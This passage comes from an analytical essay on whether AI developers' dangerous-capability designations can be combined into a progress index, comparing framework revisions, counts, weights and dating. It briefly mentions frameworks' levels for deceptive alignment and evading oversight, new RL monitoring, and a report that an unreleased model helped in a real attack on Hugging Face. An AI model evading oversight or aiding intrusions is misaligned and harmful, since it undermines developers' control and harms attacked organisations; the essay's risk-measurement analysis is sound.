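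A chart that scored each model under the framework then in force would fall from 4 for deep research to 0 for o3 in two months. The chart's builder could instead treat "below High" as unknown, since a model below High might have been either Low or Medium under the old rules. That would give o3 a score between 0 and 3. Even 3 is lower than deep research's score, because only three categories remain. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so the chart would show a decline between two versions of much the same model.

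The same method gives a score between 2 and 4 to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High in biology in July 2025. OpenAI's first High designation might therefore look like only a return to the level of five months earlier.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In its own announcement, OpenAI said more mildly that it would "evolve" the framework to join up safeguards across training and deployment, and to better reflect future models and the settings in which they operate. It also said it needed an approach that extended beyond the current document. Constantin reported that outside organizations would be involved.

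Both news reports date most of OpenAI's framework to 2023, but April 2025 matters more for interpreting its labels because that is when OpenAI settled on the present levels and categories.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. It made its first Critical designation on September 1, two weeks after the announcement, and still used the April 2025 rules. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Full safety cases are evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called them an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

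OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assessed models in the same three categories against High and Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its findings that both GPT-6.2 models met Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to meet High in AI self-improvement. This is one of OpenAI's most significant designations, but if the next version redefines that level, few later designations may be comparable to it.

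Some of OpenAI's new rules already don't use the levels. In August, OpenAI began requiring its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools on models "of Sol capability or higher", a threshold defined by a particular model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A day after the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, with containment during research, alignment testing before internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Anthropic made a similar change in February, moving from fixed levels toward arguments about risk. If OpenAI's next framework follows these documents, it may have fewer levels to plot.

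A series can also break when different people apply a definition, even if the text stays the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether this happened at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Google DeepMind: levels that moved

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set Critical Capability Levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Biosecurity had two, one for helping amateurs with known threats and one for helping experts with novel ones. Version 2.0, in February 2025, replaced both with a single level for CBRN weapons, which described help for actors with few resources. Anterola and colleagues found no published Google DeepMind counterpart to the other companies' expert-level weapons thresholds, but the 2024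 biosecurity level for experts was one.

Version 2.0 also removed the autonomy domain and added levels for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developer did not intend. Version 3.0, in September 2025, extended the company's plans for machine-learning research to cover misaligned models as well as misuse, and by version 3.1 the company had merged the two subjects. The tracked level for misalignment in version 3.1 covers nearly the same ability, evading basic oversight, as the lower of the 2025 levels for deceptive alignment. A model with that ability would have reached a CCL in 2025, but from April 2026 it would reach only the less severe tracked level, which an index of CCLs would leave out.

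In biology, tracked levels did the opposite and let Google DeepMind announce a level for models that fall short of the Critical Capability Level, a year after OpenAI had removed its own lower levels. An index that included tracked levels would show Google DeepMind's models becoming more dangerous in April 2026 if the company only applied the new level to models it already had.

Version 3.0 also introduced Google DeepMind's CCL for harmful manipulation, in September 2025. OpenAI had levels for this kind of risk, which it called persuasion, from December 2023 until it dropped them in April 2025. The two companies have never had levels for it in force at the same time, so nobody could have compared their designations on it.

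### Joining a broken series

Statisticians often have to change a definition and still need a continuous series. Their usual solution is to measure the same things under both the old and the new rules. If a price index stands at *O* under the old method and *N* under the new one in the same month, the link factor is

*k* = *N* / *O*

and multiplying all the earlier values by *k* puts them on the new footing. With *O* = 120 and *N* = 126, *k* is 1.05, and an earlier value of 100 becomes 105. The method assumes that the two measures would have differed by the same proportion in the earlier months.

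Before the US Bureau of Labor Statistics redesigned its household survey of employment in 1994, it put the new questions to a separate sample for about 18 months while the old survey continued. The bureau also publishes a research version of its consumer price index that recalculates inflation back to the late 1970s using current methods. A developer that revises its framework could likewise rate new models under the old text for a while, or rate old models again under the new text.

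Labels have no link factor, because they are not numbers that can be multiplied. The equivalent is a table showing how models with each old label are rated under the new rules. OpenAI could build one by rating its six older systems again. If all of them fell below High, the table would convert both Low and Medium to "below High". That conversion would be valid, but only in one direction, since nobody could recover the old ratings from the new ones. The converted ratings would be consistent, but they would form a flat line from 2023 until ChatGPT agent in July 2025, so they would not show how much OpenAI's models improved in those years.

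The only way to continue the series for persuasion is to test current models against the 2023 text, because the 2025 framework has no persuasion rule that could be applied to GPT-4o. OpenAI could do this, and outside researchers could attempt it with the public versions of the models.

None of the three companies appears to have published designations of the same models under both an old and a new version of its framework. Anthropic comes closest with its Risk Reports, which it introduced in version 3.0 and plans to publish every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models and activities as of a set date, so a model covered by reports before and after a revision would be assessed twice. But Anthropic assesses overall risk in these reports, including the effect of safeguards, and both the safeguards and the evidence may have changed between reports. A reader couldn't tell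 how much of any difference came from the new wording.

Developers often run old and new models on the same tests, as OpenAI did when it published SecureBio's scores for o3 and GPT-5. This keeps the scores comparable across a revision, but it doesn't show how the developer would have labeled the older model under the new rules. A second rating would have been especially useful at Google DeepMind, where Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons under one version of the framework and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the next, version 3.0. Rating Deep Think again under version 3.0 would have shown whether the new rules alone could explain the difference.

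OpenAI will have a similar opportunity when it publishes its next framework. It already has the test results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so rating them under both the old and new versions would mostly require a second judgment from its Safety Advisory Group. This would be harder for models from 2023 or 2024, which only the developer can run without refusals. A fresh assessment with current tools might also find abilities that the original testers missed, so the company would have to judge the same evidence under both versions to isolate the effect of the wording.

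### Corrections or retreats

The developers give good reasons for revising. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later. By 2026 it had found that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

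Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's evolving practices. That is a reasonable purpose for a safety policy, but it makes the framework a poor measure of AI progress, because a measure has to stay the same while the thing it measures changes.

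Critics worry that the revisions make the promises easier to keep. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, with a more sensible structure and more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But the commentary concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally do not say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then the company's chief of preparedness, said automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance".

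Similar doubts apply to Anthropic. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with the present split between company plans and industry-wide recommendations. The new version binds Anthropic to less, and the company adopted it as its models were approaching the old thresholds. Anthropic argues, perhaps correctly, that if one company paused, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace.

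The dispute over motives matters a great deal for whether to trust these companies, but it matters less for an index. In an invented example, a developer releases three models whose dangerous abilities score 50, 60 and 70 on a fixed scale. Its threshold is 55 for the first two, and it raises the threshold to 75 before testing the third.

| Model | Ability | Threshold in force | Published result | If danger starts at 75 | If danger starts at 55 |
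|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 55 | Below | Below | Below |
| Second | 60 | 55 | Reached | Below | Reached |
| Third | 70 | 75 | Below | Below | Reached |

The published results show a dangerous model followed by a safer one, although ability rose throughout. If the developer raised the threshold because new research found that the danger starts at 75, the second model's designation was a false alarm. If it raised the threshold to avoid a burdensome designation, and the danger really starts at 55, the third model should have received one. The published series is wrong in both cases, but an outsider who sees only the labels cannot tell which entry to correct.

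## What happens when designations are counted or lined up by date

An index builder who knows about these mismatches might still pool the designations, hoping that the errors cancel out over many announcements. By late 2026, the three developers had made enough announcements to check whether they do.

### The record from May 2025 to November 2026

The table lists the main announcements, with the policy version in force on each date. OpenAI's version 2 is its April 2025 framework. In its reports on individual models, Anthropic calls its lower and upper weapons thresholds "CB-1" and "CB-2".

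| Date | Developer and model | Domain and label | Status | Policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Weapons: ASL-3 | Precaution | 2.2 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology: High | "Treated as", a precaution | 2 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Biology: High | "Treated as", a precaution | 2 |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN: CCL | Alert threshold met; "cannot rule out" the CCL, later judged below it | 2.0 |
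| November 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber: no designation | Alert threshold met, CCL not reached | 3.0 |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber: High; biology: High | "Treating" as High in both | 2 |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Weapons: CB-1 | "Likely crossed" | 3.1 |
| April 23, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Cyber: High | Exact wording not established | 2 |
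| May 5, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant | Cyber: High | "Treated as" | 2 |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Weapons: CB-1 | "Treat" as having it; CB-2 not crossed | 3.3 |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Weapons: CB-1 | "Treat" as having it | 3.3 or 3.4 |
| July 9, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Cyber: High; biology: High | "Treating" as High in both | 2 |
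| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber: Critical | "Cannot rule out" | 2 |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber: Critical | "Meets" | 2 |
| September 1, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Weapons: CB-1 | "Has" it; falls short of CB-2, with some uncertainty | 3.4 |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biology: High | "Treating" as High, a precaution | 2 |
| October 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon | All domains | Not established | 3.1 |
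| October 28, 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Carbon | All domains | Not established | 3.1 |
| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Weapons; AI research | Weapons not established; AI research not met, with uncertainty | 3.4 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, no model named | AI research | Threshold met | 3.4 |
| November 17, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Cyber: Critical; biology: High; self-improvement: High (Astra only) | "Meet" | 2 |

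The entry for Mythos Preview is based on *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment. The table leaves out several models in the GPT-5 series that OpenAI also treated as High in biology.

"Not established" could mean anything from "below every marker" to "above the main threshold", so nobody should enter it as a zero. Gemini 4 Argon might need more than one entry, because Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the Critical Capability Level in CBRN weapons and the tracked level below it separately, and the model could have reached one without the other. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, describes that model's cybersecurity capabilities as state of the art, but this description compares the model with others and doesn't place it at a level.

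### Counting every designation

The simplest index adds one point for each model at each level in each domain. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. It treated all three as High in both cybersecurity and biology, and found that none reached High in self-improvement. The index would therefore rise by six points in one day. If it counted only the first time a developer reached each level in each domain, it would not rise at all, because OpenAI had already reached High in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026.

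The two methods rank OpenAI's next releases very differently.

| Release | All designations | First crossings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2, November | 5 | 1 |

By the full count, GPT-5.6 has six points and GPT-6 Astra has two, which would make GPT-5.6 three times as important as the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest level for hacking. Counting the "cannot rule out" statement of August 7 could give Astra a third point, which is still only half of GPT-5.6's total.

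If a developer makes *f* releases a year, with *m* models in each, and every model is at a designated level in *d* domains, its yearly count is

*D* = *f* × *m* × *d*

Only *d*, the number of domains in which a model is at a designated level, relates to dangerous capabilities. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, each at a designated level in two domains. The first releases one model twice a year and gets 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 points. The second releases three model sizes four times a year and gets 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The second developer appears to be progressing six times as fast because it offers more sizes and updates them more often.

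Models in the same family also differ in how dangerous they are, even when they share a label. OpenAI served Sol and Terra with new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer, but it did not list Luna among the models with this protection. Counting designations still gives Luna as many points as Sol.

It isn't obvious what should count as a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos. An index that counts product names would give Anthropic two entries for one set of capabilities. Counting underlying models would fix this, but it wouldn't suit OpenAI, whose first High designation in biology went to ChatGPT agent, a product that combined a model with tools.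 When OpenAI introduced another agent product in September 2026, the always-on assistants called Dots, it added an appendix to the card for GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers them, instead of publishing a separate card (OpenAI, 2026). Dots may therefore have added no designation to the count, even though ChatGPT agent did.

Many designations are also carried over from earlier models. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology because it had done so for other models in the GPT-5 series. The new model performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on tacit knowledge and unpublished laboratory protocols, and GPT-5.2-Codex remained the best model on virology. Keeping the safeguards was sensible because a similarly capable model needs similar protection, but a count of designations would rise by one even though these tests showed no clear gain in capability.

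Similarly, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released.

### Counting only first crossings

A first-crossing count avoids most of these problems because extra model sizes and routine updates add nothing to it. By this count, OpenAI has four points in the table: High in biology, High in cybersecurity, Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement. Anthropic has two, one for weapons and one for AI research. The table does not establish any for Google DeepMind.

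This ranking partly reflects differences in policy, since OpenAI has more levels to cross and earned two of its four points in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has no threshold. Google DeepMind's zero depends on the two Gemini 4 models and on how the index handles Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. If "cannot rule out" earns a point, Google DeepMind gained one in 2025 and lost it after further analysis.

The dates also depend on whether an index counts precautionary designations. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and was still calling the designation precautionary in September 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the GPT-6.2 card as stating that both models "meet" High in biology. An index that leaves out precautionary designations could therefore date OpenAI's first crossing in biology 16 months later than one that includes them. The scores do not explain the firmer wording, since Mowshowitz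 found that results on the tests for High had slipped slightly since GPT-6 Astra.

A bigger weakness is that the count soon runs out of levels. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so its cyber count reached its maximum on September 1, 2026. The GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI described in November as its most capable for cybersecurity tasks, added nothing to that count, and no later model can add to it under the same framework. Across all domains, OpenAI has only two first crossings left, Critical in biology and Critical in self-improvement. Once it announces those, the index will stay flat however fast its models improve.

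Counting designations misses progress between levels. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published terms, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold in cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3 Pro had the same result, although ConductAtlas interprets Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card as indicating greater cyber capability.

A count of first crossings can miss changes in how a company assesses and handles risk. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its upper weapons threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. As gentic.news points out, the company introduced protective measures for both weapons thresholds, although it concluded that the model met only the lower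 one. The count records no change because Anthropic had met the lower threshold a year earlier and said that the upper one remained uncrossed.

The growing doubt is probably a sign of progress, but this is hard to confirm because Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 on May 26, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. The judgment may have become less clear because the model was more capable, because the new wording was harder to apply, or both.

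### Choosing a weight

Both counts wrongly treat High and Critical as equal. An index could try to correct this by giving the upper level more points. Suppose a lower-level designation is worth one point, developer A announces two of them, and developer B announces one upper-level designation.

| Value of the upper level | A's score | B's score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
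| 3 | 2 | 3 | B |

The facts are the same in every row. The developers' policies give no reason to prefer one of these weights over another, so which one ranks first depends on an arbitrary choice.

The same thing happens with OpenAI's real releases. If Critical is worth *w*, GPT-5.6 scores 6, GPT-6 Astra scores *w* + 1, and GPT-6.2 scores 2*w* + 3.

| Value of Critical | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 |
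|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 15 |

Astra outscores GPT-5.6 only if a Critical designation counts more than five times as much as a High one. If someone building the index set the weight at 6 because they thought Astra should obviously score higher, the weight would come from their opinion of the two releases, and the index could not be evidence for that opinion.

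An index could avoid counting families by scoring only the highest level a developer has reached in each domain. If High scores 1 and Critical scores *w*, OpenAI would have 2 points in July, 1 + *w* in September and 2 + *w* in November. The index rises by *w* − 1 over the summer, when OpenAI moved from High to Critical in cybersecurity, and by 1 in the autumn, when it reached High in self-improvement. At a weight of 2, the index rises equally fast in both periods. At 3, it rises twice as fast in the summer as in the autumn, and at 1.5, half as fast. The builder's choice of weight therefore determines whether the chart shows progress slowing down, holding steady or speeding up.

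An index could weight designations by the amount of harm they refer to. In biology, OpenAI's Critical level refers to potentially millions of deaths, while severe harm, the standard for High, starts at thousands. That suggests a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. Applying that ratio to all designations gives GPT-5.6 a score of 6, GPT-6 Astra 1,001 and GPT-6.2 2,003. The High designations then barely affect the results, and GPT-6.2 scores twice as much as GPT-6 Astra mainly because OpenAI released two models instead of one. The ratio also has no basis in cybersecurity, where OpenAI gives no death toll for Critical. Even a good estimate of relative harm would not measure how much more capable a model had become, because a small gain in ability can remove the last obstacle to a very large harm.

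A panel of experts could also set the weights. This would make the choice open and consistent, and it might be useful for some purposes, such as deciding which announcements deserve attention first. But the panel would still need separate weights for each domain and each company's thresholds. To set them, its members would have to decide how far apart the levels are, which is what the index was supposed to measure.

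### The first biology designations of 2025

A timeline puts announcements in date order, without weights, and ranks earlier developers ahead of later ones. The first biology announcements of 2025 seem well suited to this method because all three companies' thresholds concern help for people with limited skills or resources.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May | July | August |
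| System | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Finding | Could not show that the model was well below the threshold | Treated the system as High without definitive evidence | Could not rule out the CCL, then later did |
| Age of the policy version | Days | Three months | Six months |

The August date is the date of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Anthropic's announcement came first, OpenAI's about two months later and Google DeepMind's third. Differences in ability are one possible explanation for this order, but there are several others, and none of the three announcements was a lasting finding that a model had the capability.

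The order of designations depends partly on how each company handled doubt. OpenAI judged GPT-5 more cautiously than it had judged o3, though the two models did about equally well on outside biology tests. If it had judged o3 as cautiously, its first designation would have come with o3's release in April, before Anthropic's instead of after it, without any change in the models.

Designation dates also depend on launch schedules, because companies usually publish their findings when they launch something. A model that misses a May launch is therefore unlikely to be designated in May. The systems also differed in kind. ChatGPT agent could search the web, which probably helped it on SecureBio's questions about the scientific literature, so its designation may partly reflect the addition of web search.

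Safeguards can also delay an announcement, since Anthropic had to have its ASL-3 protections ready before it could deploy Claude Opus 4. OpenAI says it set out stronger biology safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching High. It designated ChatGPT agent as High a month later. A company that finishes its safeguards sooner can release its model sooner, so its designation appears earlier on the timeline.

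Different definitions of harm and different baselines could also have changed the order. The three dates span about three months, while in the earlier example of two developers with equal models, different evidence rules alone produced a six-month gap.

Comparing only positive findings gives the same order, which is mildly reassuring, but this comparison has the same weaknesses as the first. Anthropic judged on September 1, 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, and OpenAI adopted firmer wording on biology with GPT-6.2 in November. Anthropic is again first by about two months. Both companies had by then applied the safeguards for more than a year, so neither had much reason to hurry from treating a model as having the capability to saying that it does.

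### Which date to use

Even for a single model, a timeline could use the date when the developer trained it, began using it internally, reached a conclusion about its capabilities, announced that conclusion or released the model. OpenAI published unusually many of these dates for Astra.

| Event | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is already running Astra internally | By August 7 |
| OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical | August 6 |
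| OpenAI announces that conclusion | August 7 |
| OpenAI announces that Astra meets Critical | September 1 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | September 3 |

The first conclusion about Astra came on August 6, 28 days before its release. OpenAI disclosed the designations for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex when it launched them, so the launch dates are the only public dates for those findings. Dating Astra to August 6 and the other two to their launches would make OpenAI's recent progress look about four weeks faster than using launch dates for all three.

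Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced on September 30 that Google DeepMind's model would roll out soon. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, set out the company's approach to the model's safety on October 13. A chart based on model announcements would place Argon 13 days earlier than one based on safety statements.

A company can also act on a risk before it has a model to designate. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* on December 10 that OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a High risk and was training them for defensive cybersecurity work. The first High designation in cybersecurity came 57 days later.

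Delays shift the dates further, and a timeline of releases does not show whether a delay interrupted training or only postponed the release. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large paused run, intended for future versions of Astra, on August 28. Such a pause slows real progress, because the model does not improve while training is stopped. Anthropic's decision in November to hold back a finished model for six weeks delayed only the release.

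Some models may never appear in an index of public designations. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI had not named publicly, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. The index has no entry for this model, although its part in a real break-in is better evidence of hacking ability than many test scores. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) likewise discusses a model that it calls only "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5.

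The right date depends on the question. The date training ended is best for studying how fast capability grows, but developers seldom publish it. The release date is better for studying when the public first faced a risk. The date of the finding shows when the company knew, but it isn't public for most models in the table.

### The 208 days from High to Critical

The order of designations is most informative when they share a developer, a domain and a policy version. OpenAI's cyber designations meet all three conditions. Under its April 2025 framework, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on February 5, 2026 and announced 208 days later, on September 1, that Astra met the Critical threshold.

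However, the first statement was a precaution, while the second was a positive finding. An interval between two precautions would end on August 7, when OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical, and would last 183 days.

Comparing two positive findings is harder, because OpenAI never clearly announced the first one and its wording for GPT-5.6 Sol varied. If GPT-5.6 is taken as the first positive case, the interval shrinks to 54 days. The possible answers are therefore:

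| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| High as a precaution, February 5 | Critical as a positive finding, September 1 | 208 |
| High as a precaution, February 5 | Critical not ruled out, August 7 | 183 |
| High as a positive finding, July 9 at the earliest clear case | Critical as a positive finding, September 1 | 54 |

None of these intervals is the time OpenAI's models took to go from High to Critical capability. GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex on Irregular's tests, so an earlier model may already have had High capability. Astra may have reached Critical well before OpenAI tested it for that level.

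The interval doesn't give a rate of progress either. It can't be extended another 208 days to predict a new level on March 28, 2027, because OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical. The interval also can't show that hacking ability grew faster than biological ability. OpenAI's models were still at High in biology in November 2026, 16 months after the first designation there, but the distance from High to Critical may be much greater in biology.

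Good evidence supports the order itself. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could identify flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. Less than two months later, Astra had built complete chains of exploits against such targets.

An outside test agrees. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the results:

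| Model | OpenAI's cyber designation | Tests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11; an unrelated technical fault stopped the 12th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 |

The two Critical models did far better than the High one, so in this case the higher label corresponded to greater ability. The result does not show how the two Critical models compare, because both completed every test that ran to the end.

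This kind of ordering works best for a developer's strongest models, because a later release can be weaker than an earlier one. Anthropic, for example, found its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. Two models with the same label can also differ widely in capability. OpenAI designated both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, but called the GPT-5.6 family a meaningful step up in that domain.

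## Whether common tests could join the three scales

Counting designations and lining them up by date both take the labels at face value. A more careful index builder could treat each label as the result of a test of unknown difficulty and estimate that difficulty from the data. This is the best case for pooling, because the approach already works for benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of them into one score, even though a coding test and a mathematics test, like ASL-3 and High, don't share a unit.

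### How the ECI joins different benchmarks

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index. It resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model *m* has an ability *C*<sub>m</sub>, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*<sub>b</sub> on the same scale. The model's expected score is

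score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope *α*<sub>b</sub> sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

Nobody has to know the abilities or difficulties beforehand, because a computer estimates them by looking for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Models tested on several benchmarks link models that have no benchmark in common. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

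| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Z | Not taken | 50% | 4 |

Y's score on the easy test puts it 2 units above X, and its score on the hard test puts that test's difficulty 2 units above Y. Z matches the difficulty of the hard test, so Z is 4 units above X, although X and Z never took the same test. Without Y, the scores would not show where Z is relative to X.

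Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. The resulting ability estimates correlate closely with a separate measure, the length of task a model can complete. They also put competing developers' models on one scale. In Epoch AI's series of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1 scores about 143, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 145 and OpenAI's o3 about 147. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later took the lead with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

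A single score doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field, which is a serious drawback if that field is virology. Still, the ECI shows that tests without a common unit can be placed on a common scale if enough models are tested on more than one of them.

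### The same equation for designations

Suppose that developer *d* designates model *m* when

*C*<sub>m</sub> + *ε*<sub>m</sub> > *T*<sub>d</sub>

Here *C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's ability in one domain, *ε*<sub>m</sub> is the error in the developer's assessment, and *T*<sub>d</sub> is the level at which the developer makes the designation. *T*<sub>d</sub> depends on both the written threshold and the evidence rule, because a cautious developer makes the designation at a lower ability. If the errors follow a suitable distribution, the chance of a designation follows the same S-shaped curve as a benchmark score, with *T*<sub>d</sub> in place of the benchmark's difficulty.

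The analogy fails at this point because each developer rates only its own models. No model is rated under more than one policy, so none can link the three scales the way model Y links the benchmarks.

The table gives two accounts of the same six labels. To keep it simple, the errors are all zero.

| | Ability, first account | Ability, second account | Designated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first model | 90 | 90 | No |
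| A's second model | 98 | 98 | No |
| A's third model | 104 | 104 | Yes |
| *A's threshold* | *100* | *100* | |
| B's first model | 92 | 112 | No |
| B's second model | 99 | 119 | No |
| B's third model | 105 | 125 | Yes |
| *B's threshold* | *100* | *120* | |

The second account adds 20 points to everything at developer B. The two companies are about level in the first account, but in the second B's weakest model is better than A's best. Both accounts fit the labels perfectly, and so would any other constant in place of 20, because adding the same amount to both sides of the inequality doesn't affect whether it holds. For the same reason, a thousand more models from each company would not help determine the constant.

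Multiplying B's abilities, threshold and errors by three also leaves every label unchanged, so the labels can't show whether B is improving as fast as A or three times as fast.

The ECI has a milder version of this problem. Adding a constant to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any predicted score, so Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of one benchmark at 0. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current convention, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These conventions are harmless because they move all the models together. Designations leave a separate constant undetermined for each developer, and readers of the index want to know the difference between those constants.

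An index builder could link the three scales from the labels alone by assuming that all the developers apply their designations at the same level of ability, or that their models were equally capable on some date. A pooled index that gives every company's designation the same value makes the first assumption without stating it. The differences in definitions, evidence rules and versions described in earlier sections are reasons to think that assumption is false.

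Designations also provide little data about each model. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near 0 or 100 percent do little to tell models apart. Under OpenAI's framework, each model gets only two yes-or-no results in biology.

### What would supply the missing link

One remedy is to rate the same model under two policies. Assessors applying B's policy to A's third model, which has an ability of 104, would designate it if B's threshold is 100, as in the first account, but not if it is 120, as in the second. A single rating would therefore rule out one account. To estimate B's threshold with any precision, they would need to rate several models with abilities above and below it.

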